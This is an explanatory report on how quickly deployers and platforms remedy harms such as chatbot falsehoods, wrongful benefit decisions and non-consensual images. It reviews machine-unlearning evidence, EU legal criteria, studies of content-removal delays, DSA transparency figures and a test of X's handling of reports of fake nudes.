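A deployed chatbot also stores information outside its weights, in search indexes, caches, saved conversations and the notes it keeps about users. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) review research up to 25 August 2026 and find that evidence about the model alone does not show that the information is gone from the whole system. Later training, a rebuilt index or a backup that was offline during the deletion can restore it. When an outside company acknowledges a deletion request, it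 may only be confirming receipt.

Xu and colleagues also compared what nine selected studies had tested. Most measured whether the target information was gone and whether the model still worked well. Only three tested whether the information stayed gone after later changes, and only two checked whether every place that held it had been covered. All of these tests were partial. So the research is weakest on recurrence and copies, which a victim would most want to know about.

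Their own standard requires the tester to set a limit in advance for how much influence the information may still have. The system passes only if it stays within that limit on every known route to the information, under every kind of access tested and at every scheduled check, without losing too much of its other abilities. They suggest recording the time until the required checks pass, which is a close machine equivalent of time to remediation. By this strict standard, a name filter counts as Contained, and few language-model cases could qualify as Cleared today.

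The law is unsettled on whether a filter is enough. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a company usually has one month to act on an erasure request and can extend that by two. But the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark have argued that a model's weights store only statistical relationships between pieces of words, not personal data, as *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) explains. If they are right, the right to erasure would cover saved conversations and indexes but probably not the weights. Holmen's complaint relies instead on the GDPR's accuracy rule, which requires companies to take every reasonable step to correct inaccurate data without delay.

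### How reversibility changes with time

Reversibility describes whether the person can return to the position they would have been in without the harm, and how long that remains possible. It can be written as R(t), the share of the harm that the deployer could still undo if it acted t days after the harm began.

R(t) stays close to 1 for some harms. A platform can restore a wrongly locked account after a day or a year, although the owner loses the use of it in the meantime. For other harms, R(t) drops suddenly at a deadline, as when a bailiff changes the locks, or declines as more people save an image. R(t) is zero from the start for some harms, such as when a chatbot gives a woman's address to the man she is hiding from.

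One case often includes harms that can be corrected at any time, harms that can be corrected only before a deadline, and harms that can never be corrected. The city can repay the tenant's €1,800 at any time, but it could save her home only until 20 May, and it can never undo her weeks of worry. It restarted her benefit before she was evicted, but the repayment that would have cleared her rent arrears came 12 days after the eviction.

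For harms with a deadline, the share of cases that the deployer corrects in time is more informative than the mean correction time. Suppose two cities each wrongly stop the benefits of ten tenants, who will all lose their homes if the error lasts more than 30 days. City A corrects every case in 28 days, while City B corrects eight in 5 days and two in 60. City B's mean is 16 days, compared with 28 for City A, but two of its tenants lose their homes.

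Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies are to judge the severity of a harm by its "scale, scope and irremediable character", which means how grave it is, how many people it affects and how far anyone can put it right. OHCHR defines irremediable character as any limits on restoring people to a situation at least the same as, or equivalent to, the one they were in before. Money counts only as far as it can restore people in this way. A payment that gets a tenant a similar flat nearby might qualify, but the same sum given as a consolation would not. *Severe human rights impact*, from the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework, describes this criterion as "the ease or otherwise" of restoring people, which makes it a matter of degree.

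Under Principle 24, a company that can't address every harm at once should start with those that are most severe or that delay would make irremediable. A deployer that handles complaints in order of arrival, or clears the easy cases first to improve its average time, doesn't do this.

The EU AI Act has a reversibility criterion too. The Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III, and *Article 7* lets the European Commission change that list. When it does, the Commission must weigh several factors, including whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible" given the technical means available. The criterion therefore helps decide which kinds of use belong on the list, and isn't a test that providers apply to their own systems. The Commission must also weigh whether people can realistically opt out of the outcome and whether they are in a weak position relative to the deployer. Both factors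 fit the tenant's situation well.

Article 7 also provides that outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. Fundamental rights include dignity, non-discrimination and the protection of personal data, so the rule probably covers most of the harms in the cases above. This makes sense when deciding in advance which uses need strict rules, since it stops a company from arguing that its mistakes are harmless because it can fix them later. It does not help sort individual complaints, because a wrong decision with a year left to run and one with three days left would both count as not easily reversible.

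Under a more recent change to the Act, whether an AI system is legal can depend on its safeguards for correcting misuse. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and general systems that can foreseeably produce such images without significant technical changes. General systems are exempt if they have adequate safeguards to prevent this and "to correct observed or reported misuse". The text sets no time limit for the correction.

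### Is speed the wrong measure for irreversible harms?

If nobody can undo a harm, its time to full restoration is infinite, and a metric based on durations seems useless for it. The metric may even mislead, since a deployer that leaves irreversible harms out of its figures will look better the more of them it causes. Critics could also fairly argue that the only useful thing to do about irreversible harms is to prevent them.

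A harm can be irreversible and still be growing. Suppose five people receive a fake nude picture, and the number who have seen it doubles every four hours. Forty people will have seen it after 12 hours and 320 after 24. The platform can't undo those views, but taking the picture down at 12 hours instead of 24 prevents 280 more people from seeing it. Real audiences are limited, so the doubling can't last. Time to containment is therefore worth measuring even when time to restoration is not.

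Harms that are complete at once should be measured by incidence rather than time to remediation. If an AI system discloses a woman's address and the man she is hiding from reads it in the first minute, removing it in the second achieves little, and the deployer shouldn't get credit for responding quickly.

Reports should count irreversible cases separately and publish that count next to the durations. They should also keep these cases in the survival curve for restoration. If a deployer restores 80 people out of 100 and can never restore the other 20, the curve should level off at 20%. Treating those 20 as censored would make the curve fall too far.

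A count of irreversible harms is more useful if it separates those that were already irreversible when the deployer received notice from those that became irreversible afterwards. An address that reached the wrong man before anyone complained points to a failure of prevention or detection. The tenant lost her home 73 days after she told the city about its mistake, and faster repayment would have saved it.

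## How long illegal content stays online and what delay costs

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to file a statement of reasons, a short record of each moderation decision, in a public database that opened in September 2023. Each record gives the date a post went up and the date the platform acted. Researchers can use these dates to measure how long harmful content stayed online from the day it was posted, instead of from the first complaint. The records cover social media, not chatbots or benefit decisions.

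### Five platforms in 2024

*Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2024 moderation records of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. It covers only the decisions for which the platform gave illegality as its reason, about 516,000 out of 1.64 billion. The paper measures delay from an item's publication to the platform's decision and fits an exponential survival curve to each platform's delays. Such a curve assumes that an item's chance of removal doesn't change with its age, and it makes the mean delay 1.44 times the median.

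| Platform | Records | Median delay (days) | Mean delay (days) | Median from a second fit to the long delays (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 93,358 | 4 | 6 | 1,221 |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 21 | 31 | 390 |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 60 | 87 | 340 |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 94 | 136 | 360 |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 198 | 286 | 786 |

The first fit matches short delays fairly well but long ones badly. It minimises gaps in percentage points, so whether 2% or 1% of items are still up after a year barely affects the result. The second fit uses the logarithm of the share still online, so a drop from 2% to 1% counts as much as a drop from 100% to 50%.

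TikTok is the fastest of the five platforms under one fit and the slowest under the other. It seems to remove most illegal items within days, while a few stay up for years. Truong and colleagues suggest that a post's chance of removal falls with age because few people see and report old posts. They treat the two fits as rough bounds. The few items that last for years probably put TikTok's true mean well above 6 days.

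The mean delay also varies by type of content, from 1 to 54 days on TikTok and from 12 to 2,362 days (more than six years) on YouTube. For intimate images on TikTok, it is about 6 days. If the exponential curve holds for these images, 72% are still up 48 hours after posting and 31% after a week. The 48-hour limit in the US Take It Down Act runs from the victim's report, not from posting, so these figures don't show whether TikTok would meet it.

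### What the records leave out

The database contains only closed cases and has no record of illegal videos that nobody has found, so it makes platforms look faster than they are.

The small number of decisions that label content illegal probably has the opposite effect. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that, in records from the second half of 2025, most platforms almost never labelled content illegal when they had found it themselves. TikTok and Snapchat said that they base all decisions about such content on their own terms of service. Facebook and Instagram were the main exceptions.

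If platforms did the same in 2024, the TikTok and Snapchat data consist mostly of content that someone outside the company reported, and would leave out posts that the platform's own software caught, perhaps within minutes. The delays in the table may then overstate how long illegal content as a whole stays online, but be closer to the delay for a person whose picture the software missed.

Some platforms report doubtful dates. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, examined 1.58 billion records from March to October 2024 and found that X reported a delay of exactly zero between publication and moderation. Facebook showed a steady one-month lag for some decisions, which might come from reviewing posts in batches. Truong and colleagues left out X because of its suspicious dates, and Pinterest and LinkedIn because they had too few records of illegal content.

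Records can also be missing altogether. X reported taking 388,095 actions after users' notices in the second half of 2025, but Trujillo and colleagues found no matching records in the database.

### How the simulation works

The records show how long illegal posts last but not how many people see them. Truong and colleagues estimated the effect of delay on exposure with a simulated social network:

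1. They built a network of 10,006 accounts, each following about 180 others. They took it from the most densely connected part of a sample of Twitter users who had shared news links.
2. At each step, an account may post a new message or reshare one from its feed. It is likelier to choose messages that are appealing, recent or already popular. The message then appears in its followers' feeds. Most accounts post rarely, and a few post a great deal.
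3. Some new messages are illegal. A tenth of the accounts are "high-risk", and about one in eleven of their new messages is illegal. For the other accounts the figure is about one in 900, which makes 1% overall.
4. At each step, every illegal message faces the same chance of removal. For a median delay of 4 days, that chance is 16% per day. Removal deletes the message from every feed at once.
5. The run ends when the share of illegal messages in people's feeds settles. The researchers averaged 70 runs without any removal and compared them with 70 runs for each removal delay.

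They measured prevalence (here, the share of messages in feeds that are illegal), impressions (how many times users see illegal messages) and reach (how many users see at least one).

Removal cut prevalence, reach and impressions by 95 to 100% when the mean delay was under about nine hours. When the mean delay was one day, removal cut reach and impressions by only about 60%. Beyond about 46 days, it had almost no effect on prevalence. The fitted mean delays are below 46 days for TikTok and Facebook, and well above 46 days for Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube.

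The figures for delays shorter than a day are the least reliable. The accounts' activity rates are in posts per day and the chance of removal is calculated from a delay in days, so one step of the simulation appears to represent a whole day. If so, a mean delay of nine hours means only that about 94% of illegal messages are removed at each step, and a mean delay of one day means that about 63% are. The simulation reports reductions in exposure close to these shares. The model does not cover what happens within the first few hours, when a real post can spread fastest.

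The researchers largely invented the posting process, since nobody outside the platforms knows how often people post illegal content. They used the sharing of unreliable news sites as a stand-in for illegal posting. They then varied the share of high-risk accounts from 0.1% to 10%, tried lower rates of illegal posting, and replaced the Twitter network with an artificial one. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the reduction in prevalence. But they ran only 10 to 40 simulations for each check, at median delays of two and eight days, so they could have missed small differences.

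Truong and colleagues didn't test other assumptions in their model. They assumed that legal and illegal messages spread equally well, and they acknowledge that delay would do more harm if people found illegal content more appealing. They also modeled a network of people who follow one another, whereas TikTok and YouTube recommend many videos from accounts that the viewer doesn't follow.

The simulated accounts also never react to a removal. Broniatowski (2023) found that overall engagement with anti-vaccine content on Facebook did not fall after the company removed some of it, and that the people posting it had other channels. The model would also miss a stalker who reposts a picture from a new account.

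### What removal prevents on real platforms

*The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) models delay with a formula instead of a simulated network. If each harmful post draws *n* further harmful posts on average, and *n* is below 1, the chain eventually dies out. Its average length, counting the original post, is 1 + *n* + *n*² + … = 1 / (1 − *n*). If the platform removes every post in the chain once it reaches a certain age, each post draws only *m* others on average before removal, and the total drops to 1 / (1 − *m*). The share of harm avoided is (*n* − *m*) / (1 − *m*).

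If each post draws an average of *n* = 0.75 direct responses, the chain has 4 posts in all. Removing each post after it has drawn half its responses lowers that average to *m* = 0.375 and shortens the chain to 1.6 posts, which avoids 60% of the harm. For a post with *n* = 0.44, the same removal avoids only 28%. Removal avoids a larger share of the harm from more contagious posts because it also prevents the responses to responses.

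Schneider and Rizoiu estimated these numbers from about 758,000 tweets posted in the second half of 2022 under two hashtags that other sources had linked to harmful content. The typical value of *n* was 0.75 for #climatescam and 0.44 for #americafirst, and half the direct responses to a typical post arrived within about 7 and 14 minutes, respectively. Removing harmful posts after 24 hours would avoid 29% of the harm on #climatescam and 13% on #americafirst. For #climatescam, their formula gives 47% for removal after one hour and 20% after a week, so most of the benefit of removal is lost very early and the rest is lost slowly.

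They call the time a post takes to draw half its responses its half-life, and cite a 2023 study that estimated it for several platforms. Setting three of its estimates beside the removal delays that Truong and colleagues found shows how late removals come:

| Platform | Half-life of a post | Median removal delay for illegal content | Delay in half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 21 days | About 290 |
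| Instagram | 20 hours | 60 days | 72 |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | 198 days | About 23 |

YouTube takes the most days to remove illegal content, but its videos also keep drawing viewers the longest. Relative to how long posts stay active, Facebook is the slowest of the three platforms. On all three, the median removal comes long after most of the people who respond to a post have done so.

Measurements of actual removals on Facebook give similar results. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, propose a metric called prevented dissemination. It compares a post's engagement (likes, shares and comments) at removal with the engagement a model predicts it would have had if left up. They followed public posts from news providers in English, Ukrainian and Russian and found that removal prevented only 24 to 30% of the predicted engagement.

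Facebook posts get most of their engagement soon after publication. In a study of 2.6 million posts from the summer of 2023, the median post had half its engagement within three hours, and posts had 83.5% of their total by 48 hours, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025). Removing a typical post 48 hours after publication would therefore prevent only about a sixth of its engagement.

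*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, examined even later removals. It tracked posts from 2,551 US news sources around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In the weeks before the attack, the median removed post came down after 21 hours, and removal prevented 21% of the predicted engagement. Six days after the attack, Facebook began removing older posts, and these 1,416 removals prevented less than 1% of the predicted engagement.

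Neither study measures harm to individuals directly, because engagement is not the same as views and most of the removed posts in the later study were spam. Both also miss some quick removals. Goldstein and colleagues checked the posts once a day, so they would have missed any post that Facebook blocked before publication or deleted before the next check. Facebook therefore probably prevented a larger share of engagement than they estimated.

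All four studies find that removal achieves little after the first day or so unless the content is long-lived. Their estimates differ for a one-day delay, with a 60% reduction in the simulation but 13 to 29% in the others. Part of the gap is probably due to the simulation's daily steps, which don't capture the first hours. Its removals also delete every reshare at once, and its delays vary around the mean, so many posts come down much sooner than a day. For public posts on a fast platform, the lower estimates look more realistic.

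Much of the delay occurs before anyone complains. Platforms' own reports count from the notice, so their medians look much shorter. Truong and colleagues stress that legal deadlines can't shorten the delay before a complaint. They suggest that platforms remove obviously illegal content immediately and limit the spread of doubtful items while reviewers check them. Containing doubtful items this way avoids a choice between a hasty decision and a week of exposure.

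### Which harms to individuals spread

These findings apply most directly to sexual images and false accusations in public posts, because strangers can reshare them and most of their audience sees them early. Removing such a post an hour sooner therefore matters far more on the first day than in the second month.

Elliston Berry's pictures spread too, but within one school, where nearly everyone who is going to see a picture may see it within days. By the simulation's measure, which is how much illegal content a network's users see, regardless of who they are, removing the pictures after eight and a half months achieved almost nothing. Late removal still helps a victim, because a later viewer could be a new classmate or an employer, and because she no longer has to live with knowing that the picture is up. None of these studies measured that benefit.

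A chatbot's false statement usually doesn't spread the way a public post does unless someone shares a screenshot. ChatGPT generated the invented story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen in a private conversation, and no feed carried it to other users. If ten people a month ask a chatbot about someone and get the same false answer, 120 people have read it after a year. Correcting it after six months instead of twelve prevents half of those readings, so the 46-day threshold doesn't apply and a slow correction is still worth making.

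Disclosed personal data can go either way, since a leaked list of addresses may circulate for years but a single address may never spread.

The harm from a locked account or a wrong decision doesn't depend on how many people see it. A shop owner who can't reach her customers loses roughly the same amount each day, while most of the evicted tenant's loss came on a single date. How much delay harms these people depends on their income, savings and deadlines, which records of when posts went up and came down don't include.

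## What platforms report about their own response times

To learn how quickly a platform responds to complaints, outsiders depend on figures that the platform calculates and publishes itself. The moderation records in the previous section don't contain this information.

### Two reporting channels

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish transparency reports with totals for a whole period, in addition to filing statements of reasons in the database. Since 17 February 2024, every online intermediary has had to publish a report at least once a year, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish one every six months.

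The reports count notices from users, orders from national authorities, and appeals, which a later section covers. For notices and orders, they also give the median time the platform took to act. Outsiders can't recalculate these medians from the database, because its records show whether a notice prompted the action but not when the notice arrived.

Early reports were hard to compare because they differed in format, categories and dates. Since 1 July 2025 all companies have had to use one machine-readable template, with fixed half-year periods for the largest services. The first reports to use it came out in February 2026 and cover the second half of 2025. A second round followed in August 2026. The report categories now match those in the database, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents this as a way to check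 the two sources against each other.

The DSA does not set a deadline in hours for acting on a notice. Snap, which runs Snapchat, aims to answer trusted flaggers within 48 hours. Trusted flaggers are organisations that national authorities recognise as experts in spotting illegal content, and platforms must give their notices priority. When asked where the 48-hour target came from, Snap pointed to codes of conduct, according to meeting notes from Better Internet for Kids (2026).

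### The first comparable figures

A Danish government centre compiled the February reports of eight social media platforms in Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026). The table gives its figures for five of them, with notices as monthly averages for the whole EU:

| Platform | User notices of illegal content per month | Median hours to act | Actions per 100 items reported | Harms to individuals |
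|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 128,600 | 15 | 9 | 43% of notices fall under "other" |
| TikTok | 116,498 | 6 | 30 | 18,429 notices on privacy violations, 8,389 on private or intimate images shared without consent, 5,021 on cyber harassment |
| X | 65,545 | 3 | 64 | 6,300 notices on defamation, 2,467 on cyber harassment |
| Instagram | 57,717 | 48 | 19 | 41% of notices fall under "other" |
| Snapchat | 1,070 | 63 | 44 | Median of 91 hours for deepfakes without consent, 10 hours for cyberbullying |

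Of the other three platforms, YouTube reports a median of 0 hours, Pinterest 10 and LinkedIn 416 (more than 17 days). Five of the eight medians are under a day. YouTube's is the least relevant to harmed individuals, since 61% of its notices concern copyright and it handles 57% of them automatically.

The three TikTok categories in the table make up more than a quarter of TikTok's notices. The overall median doesn't show how long the people who sent those notices waited, and waits can differ widely by type of harm. Snapchat's median for deepfakes was nine times its median for cyberbullying. LinkedIn took a median of 315 hours to act on notices of cyberstalking. If the 48-hour limit in the US Take It Down Act applied in the EU, Snapchat's median time for deepfake notices would have exceeded it by almost two days.

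This comparison isn't possible for Facebook because its form for illegal content offers only copyright, defamation, privacy, elections and "other" as categories. Meta files reports that don't fit the first four under "other", including those about the illegal sharing of images, even when the user has named the law involved.

Snapchat's count is so low because the company now includes only notices that people file through a dedicated legal form. It listed about 760,000 notices a month in its previous report. Its count of notices about the sexual exploitation and abuse of minors has fallen from more than 50,000 a month to about 100. The 63-hour median may be a poor guide to how quickly Snapchat responds to the much larger number of people who press the report button in the app.

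Snap published a second version of its first report on 1 April 2026, about five weeks after the original (*European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)*, 2026). The Danish figures come from the reports published in February.

### How companies calculate a median

Two companies can report the same median response time but measure different things, because each decides when to stop timing a case and how to combine the cases.

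Automattic, which owns Tumblr, defines its median as the time it took to respond to notices "and/or take action" on the reported content, so the measured time can end with a reply while the content is still up. An older report by X, from before the common template, gives a median "handle time" for notices. X closed many of those notices by deciding that the post could stay, including more than half of the notices in France and Germany about what X called non-consensual behaviour. These decisions are legitimate answers to a notice, but if the complaint was justified, the time they took isn't time to remediation.

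A median can also be unreliable when it covers few notices. For the same type of notice, X's median was 1 hour in Germany, 9.3 hours in France and 74.9 hours in Hungary, but the Hungarian figure covers only two notices.

OpenAI has to fill in the same template, and its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how the figures are calculated. An entry of "0 hours" means between 1 and 30 minutes. The median for a broad category is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory contains.

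Suppose a broad category has three subcategories:

- 900 notices about intimate images, with a median of 90 hours
- 20 about harassment, with a median of 8 hours
- 10 about stalking, with a median of 5 hours

By this method the category's median is 8 hours, yet at least 450 of the 930 people waited 90 hours or more. The median of all 930 notices would be close to 90 hours, unless the waits for intimate images varied enormously. A regulator who read only the category figure would think the company responded quickly, and would need the subcategory figures and their counts to find the slow queue.

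Platforms report separate response times for orders from authorities. X's older report gives a median of zero hours for acknowledging a removal order, because its system replies automatically. Acting on the order took between about 6 and 47 hours, depending on the country and the subject. Requests for user data, which police may need to identify someone who posts a fake nude anonymously, took far longer. The largest group was 4,556 requests from one country about illegal or harmful speech, with a median of 572 hours, or 24 days. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that the company cut its median response time to government orders from six hours to three in the first half of 2025.

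### Hours in the reports, weeks in the database

The database gives a much slower picture of the same platforms. The Danish centre cites an analysis by Digitalt Ansvar, a Danish non-profit, of how long content stays up before a platform moderates it, counted from upload. Trujillo and colleagues measured the same interval for Pinterest:

| Platform | Median from notice to action | From publication to action |
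|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 6 hours | 12 days (mean) |
| Facebook | 15 hours | 16.5 days (mean) |
| Snapchat | 63 hours | 18 days (mean) |
| Pinterest | 10 hours | 372 days (median) |

Most of the gap arises because transparency reports measure from when the victim reports the content, while the database measures from when it was posted. If someone posts a fake picture on 1 March, the victim finds and reports it on 12 March, and the platform removes it six hours later, the transparency report correctly records 6 hours and the database correctly records 11 days.

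The two columns also cover different content. When a platform finds a post itself, there is no notice to count from, so the post can appear only in the right-hand column. Nearly all decisions are of this kind. In the second half of 2025 TikTok filed 169 million records, and only 59,412 of them, about one in 2,850, followed an ordinary user's notice. According to the European Commission, 99% of decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms. Pinterest's 372 days may come from sweeps through old posts, which are unrelated to how it handles complaints.

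Part of the gap is just the difference between a mean and a median.

Snap's global report gives a still shorter time, a median of about one minute from detection to final action for most kinds of violation. For sexual content, it lists 5.8 million enforcements with a median of one minute. One company can thus truthfully claim a minute, 63 hours or 18 days, depending on when it starts counting and which cases it includes. Someone who finds a deepfake of herself and fills in the legal form should expect to wait closer to 63 hours.

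### Do the two channels agree?

Trujillo and colleagues tested the new template by comparing the February reports with the database. They collected all 630 million records that the eight platforms had filed for the second half of 2025 and checked user numbers, filing speed, use of automation, actions on the platform's own initiative, and actions after notices. They then scored each platform from 1 to 5 on formatting (reports only), timeliness (database only), consistency and completeness. They gave completeness the greatest weight because nobody can reconstruct missing data afterwards.

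All eight platforms had formatting problems, most of which a researcher can fix with patience. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported the accuracy of their automated tools by country, although the template requires it by language. YouTube put a link to a PDF in the field for its user numbers.

The timeliness check measured the filing delay, the time between a moderation decision and the arrival of its record in the database. The DSA requires platforms to file "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat filed on the day of the decision, and YouTube generally filed a day later. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days of the half-year, and its median delay was 17.6 days. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median delay was 30.9 days.

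Filing delay is separate from how long a victim waited. TikTok could remove a video within an hour and file the record 18 days later, and the record would still show the right removal date. But the delay leaves recent data incomplete. A researcher who downloaded the database on New Year's Eve would have missed many of TikTok's decisions from the second half of December, and might have concluded that moderation had slowed down over Christmas.

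Consistency varied even more. The two channels should give the same number of actions after ordinary users' notices, but for several platforms they don't come close:

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| Instagram | 81,599 | 89,275 |
| YouTube | 210,933 | 418,761 |
| LinkedIn | 24,570 | 484 |
| Snapchat | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |

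Snapchat's gap is consistent with the company counting only reports made through its legal form in one channel and every in-app report in the other. If so, its 63-hour median covers fewer than one in 500 of the actions it takes after users complain.

X scored 1.00 for its database records, the lowest possible score, and 4.67 for its transparency report, tied with Facebook and Instagram for the highest. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams at X handle the two channels. X labelled almost all of its 218,000 records "synthetic media", and practically all of the records show a manual review on the day the content appeared, which is as implausible as the dates X filed in 2024. TikTok never used the synthetic media label. Nobody can therefore use the database to measure how often these platforms act on AI-generated images or how quickly they do so.

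Trujillo and colleagues acknowledge that the scores involve some judgment. The scores measure how well a company follows the reporting rules, and none of the five checks covers the median times to act, so a company could report a wrong median and still get full marks.

### What the medians leave out

The template gives the median response time but doesn't show how much longer the slower half of notices take. TikTok provides a figure that platforms rarely give, the share of user-flagged content it reviews within 24 hours. Social Media Today reports that this share is 88.7%, and that TikTok took a median of 3.05 hours to act on hate speech notices in the second half of 2025. If the share held for all its notices of illegal content, about 13,000 a month would wait longer than a day. How many wait as long as a month is unknown, and the ten-case example in an earlier section showed that a few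 such cases can account for most of the hours of harm.

People waiting for a response sometimes report much longer times than the platforms do. Instagram reports a median of 10.7 hours for trusted flaggers, but Red Barnet (Save the Children Denmark), one of those flaggers, waited 10 days on average and 74 days in its slowest case. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati points out that both could be right, since a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took and the two sides may disagree about when a notice has been properly answered.

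Notices that never get an answer are a bigger problem, because they have no handling time and so can't enter a median at all. The template gives the number of notices and the number of actions, and the difference between them mixes rejected notices with ignored ones. Facebook took 9 actions per 100 items that users reported, and only 3 per 100 items from trusted flaggers, who are supposed to know illegal content when they see it. The Danish centre warns that the low figures may partly reflect unfounded notices or different ways of counting. Still, according to INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, monitors found that Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess notices from ordinary users and never assessed many of them. (The next section covers tests of this kind.)

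The figures also leave out people who never manage to file a notice. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that neither Facebook nor Instagram had a sufficiently user-friendly way to report illegal content, and that both used deceptive design. Instagram receives about 200 notices a month per million users and X about 1,000, a difference that may be partly due to their reporting forms.

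Reported response times also don't show whether a harm was fully corrected. In the older X report, the company responded to German notices of illegal or harmful speech by hiding the post in one country 17,150 times and deleting it everywhere 964 times. The response time is measured up to either action. If a post defaming a woman in Germany is hidden only there, any relatives or employer she has abroad can still read it.

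The template also has no field for recurrence. A victim's report of a repost counts as a new notice with its own short response time, because the reports count notices and items, not people. According to KPMG, independent auditors also continue to find problems with how platforms handle notices and report on moderation.

### Do AI companies publish comparable figures?

OpenAI reports its response times, at least in form. Its 2025 report covers ChatGPT, ChatGPT's web search, the customised chatbots called GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. The accompanying spreadsheets use the European Commission's template, which includes median times to act on notices. The report covers a full year, whereas the large platforms' reports cover six months, and OpenAI warns that differences between services may make the data hard to compare.

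The more serious problem is that a company can count a report as acted on without correcting the harm. The template suits a platform where a user posts something illegal and the company takes it down. OpenAI's measures include restricting content, warning users and limiting their access to the service. These can help when someone uses Sora to make a sexual video of a classmate, although OpenAI can't remove copies from other websites. They don't suit harms that the chatbot itself causes. When ChatGPT told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered his sons, the user had done nothing wrong, and removing the conversation would not have changed what the chatbot told the next person who asked. OpenAI could close such a report within an hour and record a one-hour response without correcting the error.

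ChatGPT is the first generative AI service that the Commission has designated a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Those rules require more frequent reports, one every six months. ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the half-year to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. It isn't clear whether the six-monthly reports will also cover answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web, and it apparently invented the story about Holmen in such an answer.

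## What test reports and victims' accounts show

Researchers can measure a platform's response time independently by posting a fake picture, reporting it and timing what happens. These tests have an exact starting point, and they reveal reports that the platform never answers, which a published median leaves out. Victims' accounts cover steps that the tests skip, such as finding the picture in the first place.

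### Fifty fake nudes on X

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this kind on X. Someone who finds a nude picture of herself there can report it under X's rule against non-consensual nudity and, if she took the picture herself, also for copyright infringement. A US federal law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), requires platforms to act promptly on copyright complaints, but in 2024 X's nudity rule was only company policy. The team, mostly at the University of Michigan, tested how much the choice of complaint mattered.

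They used an AI model to make nude pictures of five women who don't exist. Then they did the following:

1. They opened ten new X accounts and posted all five pictures from each, with hashtags such as #porn. This made 50 posts.
2. They waited at least ten days, which gave X time to find the pictures by itself.
3. They reported the 25 posts on five of the accounts as non-consensual nudity. About a week later they reported the 25 posts on the other five accounts as copyright infringement. Every post got its own report, written in the name of the woman it showed.
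4. They watched the posts for 21 days after the last report.

X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking 20.3 hours on average and about 13 at the fastest. It removed none of the 25 pictures in the nudity group and never replied to those reports. X temporarily suspended the five accounts in the copyright group but took no action against the five in the nudity group, although its written policy was to suspend the original poster of such images immediately and permanently.

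X removed every picture in the copyright group within 25 hours, but none in the nudity group during the three weeks of observation. If X had calculated its mean response time from closed cases alone, it could have reported 20 hours for the whole test, even though half of the pictures were still up.

In small trials before the main test, the researchers found two more obstacles. When they reported one copy of a picture, X left an identical copy online, even if the same account had posted both, so a victim has to find and report every copy. When they sent a short copyright notice in plain words, X didn't remove the picture and asked for more information. The 20-hour mean applies only to notices that already had the legal wording, which few victims would know how to write.

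### The ethics of planting nude images

Asking a platform for informed consent would spoil a test like this. The university's review board classified the study as "not regulated" because it involved no human subjects, which Li and colleagues see as a reason not to rely on such boards alone.

The researchers ran each picture through facial recognition and reverse-image searches and kept only those that matched nobody, to avoid harming a real woman by accident. They didn't promote the posts, which drew an average of eight views each in three weeks. They chose X over Reddit because Reddit depends on volunteer moderators, who would have had to look at the pictures. X receives more than 150,000 copyright notices a year, so 25 more added little work.

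One objection to the test is that image generators learn partly from sexual pictures of people who may never have agreed to that use, as the researchers acknowledge. Another is that the copyright notices contained false statements, with invented names and random addresses. Li and colleagues defend this by comparing it to earlier research that used fake profiles to look for discrimination on hiring sites, which US courts allowed. The defence seems reasonable for 25 notices, but it would be weaker if many teams did the same every month.

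### How much 25 reports can prove

X removed none of the 25 reported items, but by the usual 95% standard this is compatible with a true removal rate of up to about 11%. If X removes a share *p* of such items and decides each one independently, the chance that it removes none of 25 is (1 − *p*)²⁵, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 11%.

But the reports weren't independent. The images in the nudity group came from only five accounts and showed only five invented women. In the copyright group, X removed all the pictures of each woman within minutes of each other, which suggests that its staff or software handled them as a batch. If X also made only five decisions on the nudity reports, the calculation becomes (1 − *p*)⁵, and the true removal rate could be as high as 45%. A single cause, such as a backlog in one queue, could even explain all 25 failures.

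The comparison between the forms still holds despite this problem. Counting each woman's pictures in each group as one decision gives ten decisions. Five led to removal, all in the copyright group. If the form made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 252.

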